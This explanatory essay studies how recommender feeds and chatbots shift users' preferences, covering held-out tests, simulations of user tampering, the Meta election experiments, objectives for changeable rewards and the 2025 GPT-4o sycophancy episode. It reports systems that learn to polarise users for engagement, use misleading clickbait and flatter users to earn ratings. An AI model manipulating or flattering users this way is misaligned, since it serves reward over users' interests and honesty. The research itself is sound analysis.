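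With 2,000 people in each group, chance could move the estimate by about 3 points either way. With 200 in each, the margin would be about 9 points, and the operator could barely tell an 11-point effect from no effect. The 11 points are also a net figure, so the feed might have led 16% of people to start picking outrage clips and 5% to stop.

### What the test misses

The ranked feed can also affect the held-out group. For example, people on the ranked feed may send outrage clips to friends in the held-out group. Suppose this accounts for 2 points of the held-out group's 4-point increase. The feed's real effect is then 13 points, and the test understates it. The operator could reduce this problem by holding out whole towns instead of scattered individuals. But people who make videos for a living will still make whatever the ranked feed rewards, and held-out viewers will see those videos too.

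The test also measures only changes that happen after it begins. Suppose the operator had used two-year-old accounts, and the feed had already raised the share of outrage-pickers among them from 12% to 20%. The held-out group would also start at 20%, and if people kept that taste after the feed was removed, the test would miss the 8-point rise. Using new accounts largely avoids this problem.

People who leave can also distort the result. If 300 of the held-out group find their feed dull and quit, and half of them would have picked the outrage clip, the share among those who remain is about 19% instead of 24%, and the effect appears to be 16 points. The operator should therefore invite the people who left to choose from the July menu too.

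A menu of short clips records only preferences among short clips. If the feed had made Ruth impatient with anything longer than a minute, the operator would need a menu that included longer videos to find out. The test also can't settle whether the 11 points are unwelcome, because that depends on which of a person's preferences should count.

### Predicting the change before release

A held-out test finds an effect only after the system has changed several thousand people. In simulations, researchers have tried to predict the effect first. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model to estimate each person's preferences at the next step from past records of what people saw and chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it choose a menu for a simulated person, used the model to predict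 the pick, added that pick to the person's history, and repeated the process.

Carroll and colleagues then needed a way to judge whether a predicted change was worrying. Their method scores each recommended item by the person's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had chosen items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts.

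In their simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more the closer it lies to that direction. If both are arrows of length 1, the item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a person's taste starts at 130° and shifts to 270°, and the recommender then shows them an item at 270°. The item is worth 1, the maximum, by their present taste, but the cosine of 140°, or −0.77, by their original taste. Ordinary engagement measures would reflect only the value by their present taste.

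Carroll and colleagues started all their simulated users with tastes near 130°. They made users with certain tastes, especially those near 270°, choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. Users also tended to adopt tastes that their feed made easy to satisfy. The table gives average totals over each user's run.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
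|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-run engagement and both other values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-run engagement produced the most engagement and changed people's tastes the most, to the point that what they watched was worthless by their original standards. The recommender trained for the next choice changed tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the other two values to the training target largely prevented the shift. Engagement was then 30% lower than with the long-run recommender, but only 8% lower than with the one trained for the next choice, so the engagement an operator would lose depends on which system it already runs.

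These results assume that the researchers could see the simulated users' real tastes, which an operator cannot do with real users. When they used the trained model's estimates instead, the estimates ranked the recommenders in the right order but overrated the harmful one. A long-run recommender trained without the extra terms got an estimated combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. An operator could use such estimates to choose between two designs, but could not rely on the size of a predicted shift.

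Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Their method also needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, although it worked reasonably well when they deliberately made this assumption somewhat wrong.

Random recommendations are a doubtful standard for what is natural. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking, and object that it ignores whether people welcome a change. In the simulation, users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, away from the region where the other recommenders pushed them. If the same thing happened to a held-out group given a random feed, the gap between the groups would combine the effects of both feeds. As in a survey, the newest videos from channels a person already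 follows make a better baseline for most purposes.

### User tampering

A recommender trained on long-run clicks can change people without containing any description of what they want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term user tampering for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a strategy for maximising long-term engagement. A recommendation can change a person's opinions, which then affect what they click later. Because training rewards every click, it also rewards recommendations that increase later clicks by changing the person.

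Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Recommending articles from the opposing side gradually makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. (Some research has found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.) The recommender's only information is how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

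Recommending articles that annoy someone could increase total clicks. Suppose that ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Thirty left-wing recommendations would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Ten right-wing articles followed by twenty left-wing ones would get 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. With fewer than 19 recommendations in total, starting with the right-wing articles would get fewer clicks than recommending only left-wing ones. Training a system only for the next click would not favour starting with the right-wing articles.

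Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The recommender learned a similar strategy. For left-wing users, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which identified the type of user. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing users it did the reverse. The simulation did not allow it to polarise centrists, and from the beginning it mostly recommended articles they liked. The same pattern appeared with users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

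The polarising strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising strategy even though harmless alternatives were nearly as good. It is also encouraging for operators, who might be able to avoid this kind of tampering while losing little reward. Because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, their result shows that the training method will exploit such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

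They also examine a possible remedy: modelling a person's tastes at the outset and rewarding the system for the engagement this model predicts, rather than the engagement the system gets. The system then gains nothing by changing the person. But the model goes out of date. If Ruth became interested in politics through a friend, the app would keep showing her almost none, because the model of her original tastes didn't include that interest.

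### Experiments on real feeds

The largest set of field experiments on feeds and attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis plans and the published text. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for randomly chosen users for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected this to reduce affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other one. The newest-first feed changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation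 or political attitudes.

Related experiments changed other parts of the feed. One removed most reshared posts for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by a university research centre, reports that participants saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, but were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. Participants also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but the change had no significant effect on polarisation.

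More recent experiments on X have found effects. Gauthier and colleagues ran two experiments at once, because about a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest had been using the ranked one. Chronological-feed users whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed became more conservative, shifting by 0.12 standard deviations overall on policy and current events, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Ranked-feed users who were moved to the chronological feed did not change comparably. The ranked-feed group was three times as large, so a shortage of participants can't explain the missing effect.

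An operator would expect this asymmetry if the ranked feed had changed people before the experiment began and the change lasted, for instance through the accounts they had begun to follow. Among people newly moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The asymmetry could also arise because the ranked feed was the default, so the people on the chronological feed had mostly chosen to avoid it and may react to it differently from everybody else. Neither moving to the ranked feed nor moving off it had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

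Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platform's cooperation. In a ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down the feed, which changed how polarised people were. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer such posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, and that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

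In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a politically varied list of reliable sources. They pooled the five alternatives and estimated, using a difference in differences, that polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. People reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being, news knowledge and empathy for the other side did not change.

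The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual ranking on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, down from 16,823 for the first. The researchers found no sign that people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, but they could compare only the characteristics they had measured.

### What small and null effects mean

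An experiment that finds no effect may have missed a small one. Cunningham (2023) notes that the three Facebook feed experiments each estimated an effect on polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 on either side. An estimate of zero would therefore be consistent with a true effect of 0.027, the size that Stray and colleagues later found, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Stray and colleagues also point out that the warmth gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so their 1.5-point effect equals two and a half years of that growth. An effect too small for a large experiment to detect can still matter if it reaches a whole country.

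The null results are still informative, because these experiments would have found any large average effect of changing the feed for a few months on how people feel about the parties. In the made-up example of Ruth's app, the 11-point effect is about 0.26 standard deviations, almost ten times what Stray and colleagues found for polarisation. Taste in short clips may be much easier to change than feelings about political parties, which people form over many years. But an operator has no grounds for assuming that its own effect is close to 11 points until it runs the test.

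The Facebook and Instagram experiments provide less evidence about the effects the ranked feed had already had. They recruited existing users through invitations at the top of their feeds and surveyed them, on average, only about a month and a half after the change. Like the larger group on X, these users may still have been affected by their earlier use of the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues add that these experiments could not measure how a ranking algorithm influences what people post. When a few thousand users switch to a newest-first feed, everyone else keeps writing for the ranked one.

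By the rule used earlier for planning surveys, an operator needs about 16 / 0.03², or 17,800, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations. It needs fewer if it also uses each person's answers from before the experiment, because those predict much of the variation in the later answers. For a platform with a hundred million users, holding out 0.02% of them, or 20,000 people, would be enough.

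### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots could create a feedback loop in beliefs as well as tastes. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of the ideas in the models' answers, and developers train the next models on the result. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop entrenches people's existing beliefs, makes their beliefs less varied, and can leave a whole population stuck with a false one.

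In their mathematical model, people and one chatbot try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes new, imperfect measurements and combines them with the chatbot's estimate, which the chatbot forms from everybody's estimates. People mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source, so when Ruth's own opinion comes back to her as part of the chatbot's answer, she counts it again as fresh confirmation.

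Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. It gives each user's view a tenth of the weight that the user gives it, and users discount the chatbot's view by the same factor. Evidence that starts with one user reaches the chatbot with 0.1 of its weight, then returns to all 100 users with 0.1 of that. Its total weight after the round trip is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as before. If both factors are 0.11, the total is 1.21. After ten round trips, the evidence carries nearly seven times its proper weight if both factors are 0.11, and about an eighth if both are 0.09.

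Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth when this product is below 1 and never does when it is above 1. Above 1, the weight of early errors grows by a fixed percentage on every trip, and people's new measurements, which add weight at a steady rate, can't keep up. The theorem counts any answer except the exact truth as false and doesn't specify how large the error will be, so it is less alarming than it may sound. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that checking facts, and training models on sources other than people's opinions, would pull the system back towards the truth.

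They then ran a simulation that used language instead of numbers. A small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back. On all four topics, opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one end of the range. In one discussion, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people were copies of a language model with instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how people respond to a chatbot.

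Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and some alternative measures showed no reliable change. When they tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

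WildChat has the same weakness as the log from Ruth's app. Everyone using a given model on the site got the new version at once, so there is no held-out group to compare them with. The analysis assumes that any other cause of change would act gradually, while a new version arrives on a particular day. That is reasonable, but a new version may also lead people to bring different tasks to the chatbot, which would change the variety of their messages even if their beliefs stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

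They call for randomised trials and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some people. Such a trial could show whether a chatbot changes its users' beliefs. Testing the whole loop would be harder because it includes retraining. A developer would have to randomly assign separate communities to two groups, retrain one group's model on its own members' conversations, keep the other group's model unchanged, and compare the two groups' beliefs over several rounds.

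## Choosing an objective when preferences can change

In the made-up test of Ruth's app, the ranked feed raised the share of viewers who pick outrage clips by 11 percentage points. Many of those viewers disliked such clips in January but wanted them in July. An operator that wants to train its model on viewers' values therefore has two sets of answers from the same people, and its own feed helped produce the later set.

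*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically and compares eight objectives a designer might choose. It finds that each one either gives the system an incentive to influence people in ways they may not want, or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

### A model in which the person changes too

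Researchers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, with states, actions and a single reward function, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has several reward functions, one for each view the person might hold. A "view" is anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change the person's view as well as the state of the world. Each reward function can also score steps that happen while the person holds a different view, so Ruth in January can disapprove of clips she would enjoy in July.

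If one policy is best by every view the person could come to hold, the designer can use it. Otherwise the designer has to decide which of those views to judge policies by. In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step returns him to his original view.

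| | Score for showing conspiracy content | Score for leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's altered view | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores Bob's reactions as they occur, over ten steps. The first exposure scores −100, because he still holds his original view. He then changes, and each of the nine later exposures scores +100, bringing the total to +800. Leaving him alone throughout scores only +100, so the system will change him. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement have much the same objective, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

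Scoring every step by Bob's initial view avoids this. Ten exposures then score −1,000, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, ten exposures score +1,000. If he somehow returned to the view he held before that, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

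### Eight objectives

The table applies all eight objectives to Bob, starting from his original view. The totals are for ten steps, except in the myopic row, which covers one step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Always show | Never show | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | +800 | +100 | Changes him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | +1,000 | +100 | Changes him |
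| Initial | Bob's at the start | −1,000 | +100 | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have been without the system | −1,000 | +100 | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his view develops | Ruled out | +100 | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next step only | −100 | +10 | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged, original view | The view the designer picks | −1,000 | +100 | Leaves him alone |
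| Privileged, altered view | The view the designer picks | +1,000 | −1,000 | Changes him |
| ParetoUD | Every view Bob could come to hold | −1,000 and +1,000 | +100 and −1,000 | Leaves him alone, because the views disagree |

Six of the eight can protect Bob as he is at the start, but other examples show where they fail.

**Real-time reward** is appealing because it treats the person living through a moment as the judge of it, but it adds up scores from different views as if they were on one scale. Suppose that under a person's original view, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing them scores 0, while under their altered view, the scores are 25 and 20. Doing nothing scores higher under both views. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing totals 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system will therefore influence the person, because both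 actions score higher under the altered view.

If Bob may make his score more extreme to prevent the change, the altered Bob may do the same to bring it about, and neither has a reason to stop. This undermines a reply that a defender of real-time reward might make, that Bob's −100 is too small and someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist should score the first exposure at −1,000.

**Final reward** relies on hindsight, since people are often better able to judge an experience once it is over. It ignores who shaped that hindsight. Even with a single step, the system will change Bob, because that step scores +100 under his altered view, while doing nothing scores +10 under his original view. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge answers after reading them.

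**Initial reward** can also drive a person away from the preferences it scores by. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until an AI assistant, scoring by this initial ambition, encourages him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his original ambition.

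**Natural-shifts reward** accounts for people changing their minds without the system's influence. It scores each step by the views the person would probably have held by then if the system had left them alone. An operator could estimate these views for viewers in general from a held-out group, but not for Ruth. The objective doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also doesn't reward the system for helping someone reach a better view than they would have reached alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

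**Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies under which the person's views develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but also much of what people want from such systems. For example, a bicycle lesson that made Ruth more interested in bicycles would break the constraint. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing.

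A system that optimises **myopic reward** doesn't plan ahead, so it loses some useful abilities. Myopic reward also protects Bob only while he holds his original view. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy content scores +100 at the next step, so the system shows it to him.

**Privileged reward** works well when the designer picks the right view. Proposals to correct for people's biases, or to use what they would want if they knew more, are versions of it. Someone has to choose the view, and even a good choice can have Derek's problem, because the events that score highest under a view may also make the person abandon it.

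**ParetoUD** is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves; the other is constrained real-time reward. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every view the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that can't be improved under one view without becoming worse under another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and staying stuck is the worst outcome under every view Taylor could hold. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the objective doesn't favour either one.

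The drawback of this caution is that any single view can rule out a policy. If there is any way to turn Ruth into someone who loathes bicycles, that possible Ruth's objection is enough to rule out the repair lessons. When every active policy fails, the paper suggests that designers reflect on whether to build the system at all.

Unanimous approval may not make influence harmless either. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by making him more anxious about dehydration, which persuades him to aim for three. ParetoUD selects this influence, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

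### How far ahead the system plans

Designers also choose the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards the system counts. With real-time scoring over two steps, changing Bob gives −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone gives 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system changes him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two views and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. A short horizon also prevents some kinds of influence. If it takes twenty evenings to get Ruth used to watching until midnight, a system trained on the results of one evening can't learn to do it on purpose.

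But a system with a short horizon ignores later losses as well as later gains. Suppose an honest clip scores 3 with Ruth and a clip with a misleading title scores 5, but being fooled makes her distrust the app, so every later clip scores 1. A system that looks one clip ahead will choose the misleading title. Over ten clips, starting with the misleading one gives 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while ten honest clips give 30. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

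However, nine honest clips followed by a misleading one do slightly better than ten honest clips. They give 32, because the plan ends before Ruth's distrust can have any effect. If the system makes a new plan after each clip, always looking ten clips ahead, it will put off the misleading clip forever. An operator's choice of when the system replans can therefore matter as much as the length of the plan.

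Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may also make it worthwhile for the system to build up a habit in the user. Even for one kind of influence, there may be no safe length. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which doing nothing scores 1 per step, while influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence has the higher total score only in plans of six to fifteen steps. A designer who tested the system at five steps and at twenty would miss the problem.

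An operator may also be optimizing over a longer horizon than it thinks. Ruth's app might choose one clip at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest session. That prediction depends on what the app shows her afterwards. If certain clips put her in the mood for an hour of viewing, the app will learn to start with them. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system which picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, and retrains its predictions on the data it produces, will converge on the best long-term strategy if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that real predictions are often poor and that real platforms filter and rearrange the results, so nobody knows how closely existing recommenders approach that strategy.

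### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a better formula couldn't separate good influence from bad. They support this by describing a second case with exactly the same structure as Bob's.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gives her energy, and once she has energy she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

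Diana's numbers are all the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. It can leave both alone, in which case Diana stays on her sofa, or nudge both, in which case Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the system to nudge only Diana, which no single objective of this kind can do.

Someone could resist the conclusion by treating Bob and Diana alike. Diana said she didn't want to be bothered, and perhaps the trainer should respect that. The paper allows for this view. But someone who holds it would probably still want influence in some cases, such as when a teacher's pupils would rather be outside, and could then find a matching pair of cases that they would judge differently.

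A stronger objection is that the description leaves out what matters. Bob comes to believe things that are false, while Diana only gets off the sofa, and a fuller model would include this difference. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to anticipate and record everything relevant on social media, where a feed may influence people's hobbies, holidays and politics. They seem right about the practical difficulty, but the objection is still useful in looking for a solution, which could involve recording how the system changes a person as well as how the person scores the result.

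Choosing an objective when preferences can change is a separate problem from inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's wants can't be distinguished from their mistakes using behaviour alone. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how Bob would score everything under every set of preferences he could have, and how each action would change him. Even with this knowledge, the designer still has to decide which of those sets of preferences to serve.

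### Letting people score the change itself

One way to tell Bob from Diana is to ask them about the change, as Ashton and Franklin propose for recommenders. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent preferences about preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one view to another.

Suppose Bob, before any exposure, scores becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000, and Diana scores becoming energetic at +50. Over ten steps of real-time scoring, changing Bob gives 800 − 1,000 = −200, so the system leaves him alone. Changing Diana gives 800 + 50 = 850, so the system nudges her.

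Counting Bob's objection once protects him only in short plans. Each later exposure adds another 100, so in plans of fourteen steps or more the system would change him anyway. To prevent this, the system would have to treat a person's objection to being changed as a limit that no later gain can outweigh.

In practice, asking for consent would require forecasting the change, which a held-out test can do only for the average viewer. It would also require a question people can answer, such as "Would you mind if using this app made you more interested in politics?" Asking afterwards would not help, because Bob, once changed, will say he is glad. But deferring to answers collected in advance brings back the problem of lock-in. Someone who said at twenty that they never wanted to become religious, or to care about gardening, may be entitled to change their mind.

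A reasonable compromise would be to ask people about their preferences again at intervals, after a few weeks on a feed the model doesn't rank. They could then revise their answers while the system built to retain them isn't choosing what they see, though a few weeks may not be enough to undo a lasting change in their preferences.

### Constructive alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the claim that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably often recommend inaction, and propose regulating influence instead. Their system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, but may use only policies that satisfy a set of constraints.

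They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. They also model beliefs separately from preferences, and distinguish the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames the options. On Ruth's app, the model's choice of clip would be an action and automatic play would be part of the design. An operator could then attribute the choice of clip to the ranking model and automatic play to the people who designed the screen.

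| Constraint | What the system must do | What the operator of Ruth's app would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers of her preferences below a limit | What she would choose by each layer, and how far the choices differ |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her with little that she would rather have changed, looking back from a chosen date | Her judgement of the past months, and which parts of them the app could have changed |
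| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences within a set distance of where they would have been otherwise | Her preferences, and those she would have had under a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Not increase the factual errors behind her preferences | Which of her beliefs matter, and how accurate they are |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve her future options, especially when it is unsure what she wants | Its own uncertainty, and which choices its actions would close off |

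Some of these constraints would not be enough on their own. Reflective endorsement resembles final reward, and if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will look back with satisfaction. The epistemic integrity constraint protects him. Suppose he gave a false claim a 5% chance of being true before a month of videos and an 80% chance afterwards. His error, measured by the commonly used Brier score (the squared difference between his estimate and the truth), has risen from 0.05² = 0.0025 to 0.8² = 0.64, so the constraint rules out the policy. It allows nudging Diana to exercise, which doesn't make her believe anything false. The constraint applies only to factual error, not moral disagreement, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

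Bounded influence is the easiest objective to connect with a held-out test. At each step, the operator measures the gap between people's average preferences under the system and under the baseline. One limit applies to the sum of the gaps over the whole period and another to each gap. Suppose the share of viewers picking outrage clips exceeds the held-out group's by 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points in six successive months. The gaps add up to 36, so a limit of 36 on the sum would allow them, as it would a steady gap of 6 points. A limit of 5 on each gap would stop the feed in the fourth month, when the gap reaches 7.

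Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast people change, but their formula caps the size of the gap, so a feed could reach the cap in the first month. To control speed, an operator would also have to limit how much the gap grows each month. The formula also compares averages, so it would miss changes that cancel out.

The choice of baseline also matters. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, but a feed that did nothing would show a blank screen. In their clickbait example, they treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also warn that comparison with no intervention suits cases of possible manipulation, but not cases where people's preferences already reflect addiction or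 discrimination.

Kanwal and Tran presented the proposal as a sketch at a workshop in January 2026, and have not tested it on people or in simulation. They say that how to represent the layers, how to measure distance and error, and where to set each limit are all open research questions that involve value judgements. An operator could start on part of the proposal now, using held-out groups to measure average changes in taste and short quizzes to check a few beliefs. There is no agreed way to measure conflict between a viewer's wants and her values every week, and trying to do so would require collecting a great deal of personal information about her. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a weather app would face few requirements and a companion that someone talks to every day would face many more.

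### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour will work once preferences can change, but they remain cautiously optimistic. Teachers, doctors and friends have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose wishes are changing, yet they mostly manage to help in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, countries still hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining many people's preferences satisfies every reasonable requirement.

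The comparison with friends is only partly reassuring. A friend who talks Diana into going for a run knows her, sees her reaction, and has to face her the next day. A feed influences millions of people whom its operator will never meet. The operator also earns money from some of the changes, and Carroll and colleagues note that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' well-being. Training can also make a system search harder for a high score than a friend usually would, and a system that searches that hard will find the cases that a roughly acceptable objective scores wrongly.

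An operator that wants its feed to behave acceptably would need rules separate from the feed's training target. It could write down in advance which changes in viewers the feed may cause (an interest in pottery, for example), which require a viewer's consent, and which it will prevent even if viewers come to like them. It would also need to test for those changes and have someone who isn't responsible for revenue decide how to respond to the results.

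The eight objectives would still help to find the cases that need a decision. Before releasing a new ranking model, the operator could predict its effects and score them by viewers' initial, final and natural preferences. If every score improves, the release is less contentious. If the final score rises while the initial one falls, as with Bob and Diana, a person has to examine how the feed affects its viewers and decide whether that is acceptable.

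## Training a chatbot on its users' reactions

A feed chooses among videos that other people made, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks. Its developer can still log users' behaviour, and the easiest entries to use are presses of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Suppose Ruth promises to go to a friend's daughter's recital and forgets. The friend is hurt, and Ruth asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It could answer that she has a lot on her mind and her friend is overreacting, or that she broke a promise and should ring him. If Ruth would press thumbs-up only for the first answer, a developer who trains the chatbot to earn thumbs-up is training it to excuse her.

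Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how it trains such updates. It first trains a base model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI also sets the weight of each signal, much as a feed's operator decides how many seconds a like is worth.

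The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how this can happen, suppose the candid answer to Ruth scores 0.30 more than the flattering one, and each of three changes to training shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of the flattering answer.

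| Changes included | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Any one | 0.18 |
| Any two | 0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

A developer who tested the changes one at a time would find that the candid answer scored well above the flattering one each time. With all three changes together, the flattering answer scores slightly higher. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so even this small difference could change the chatbot's behaviour a lot.

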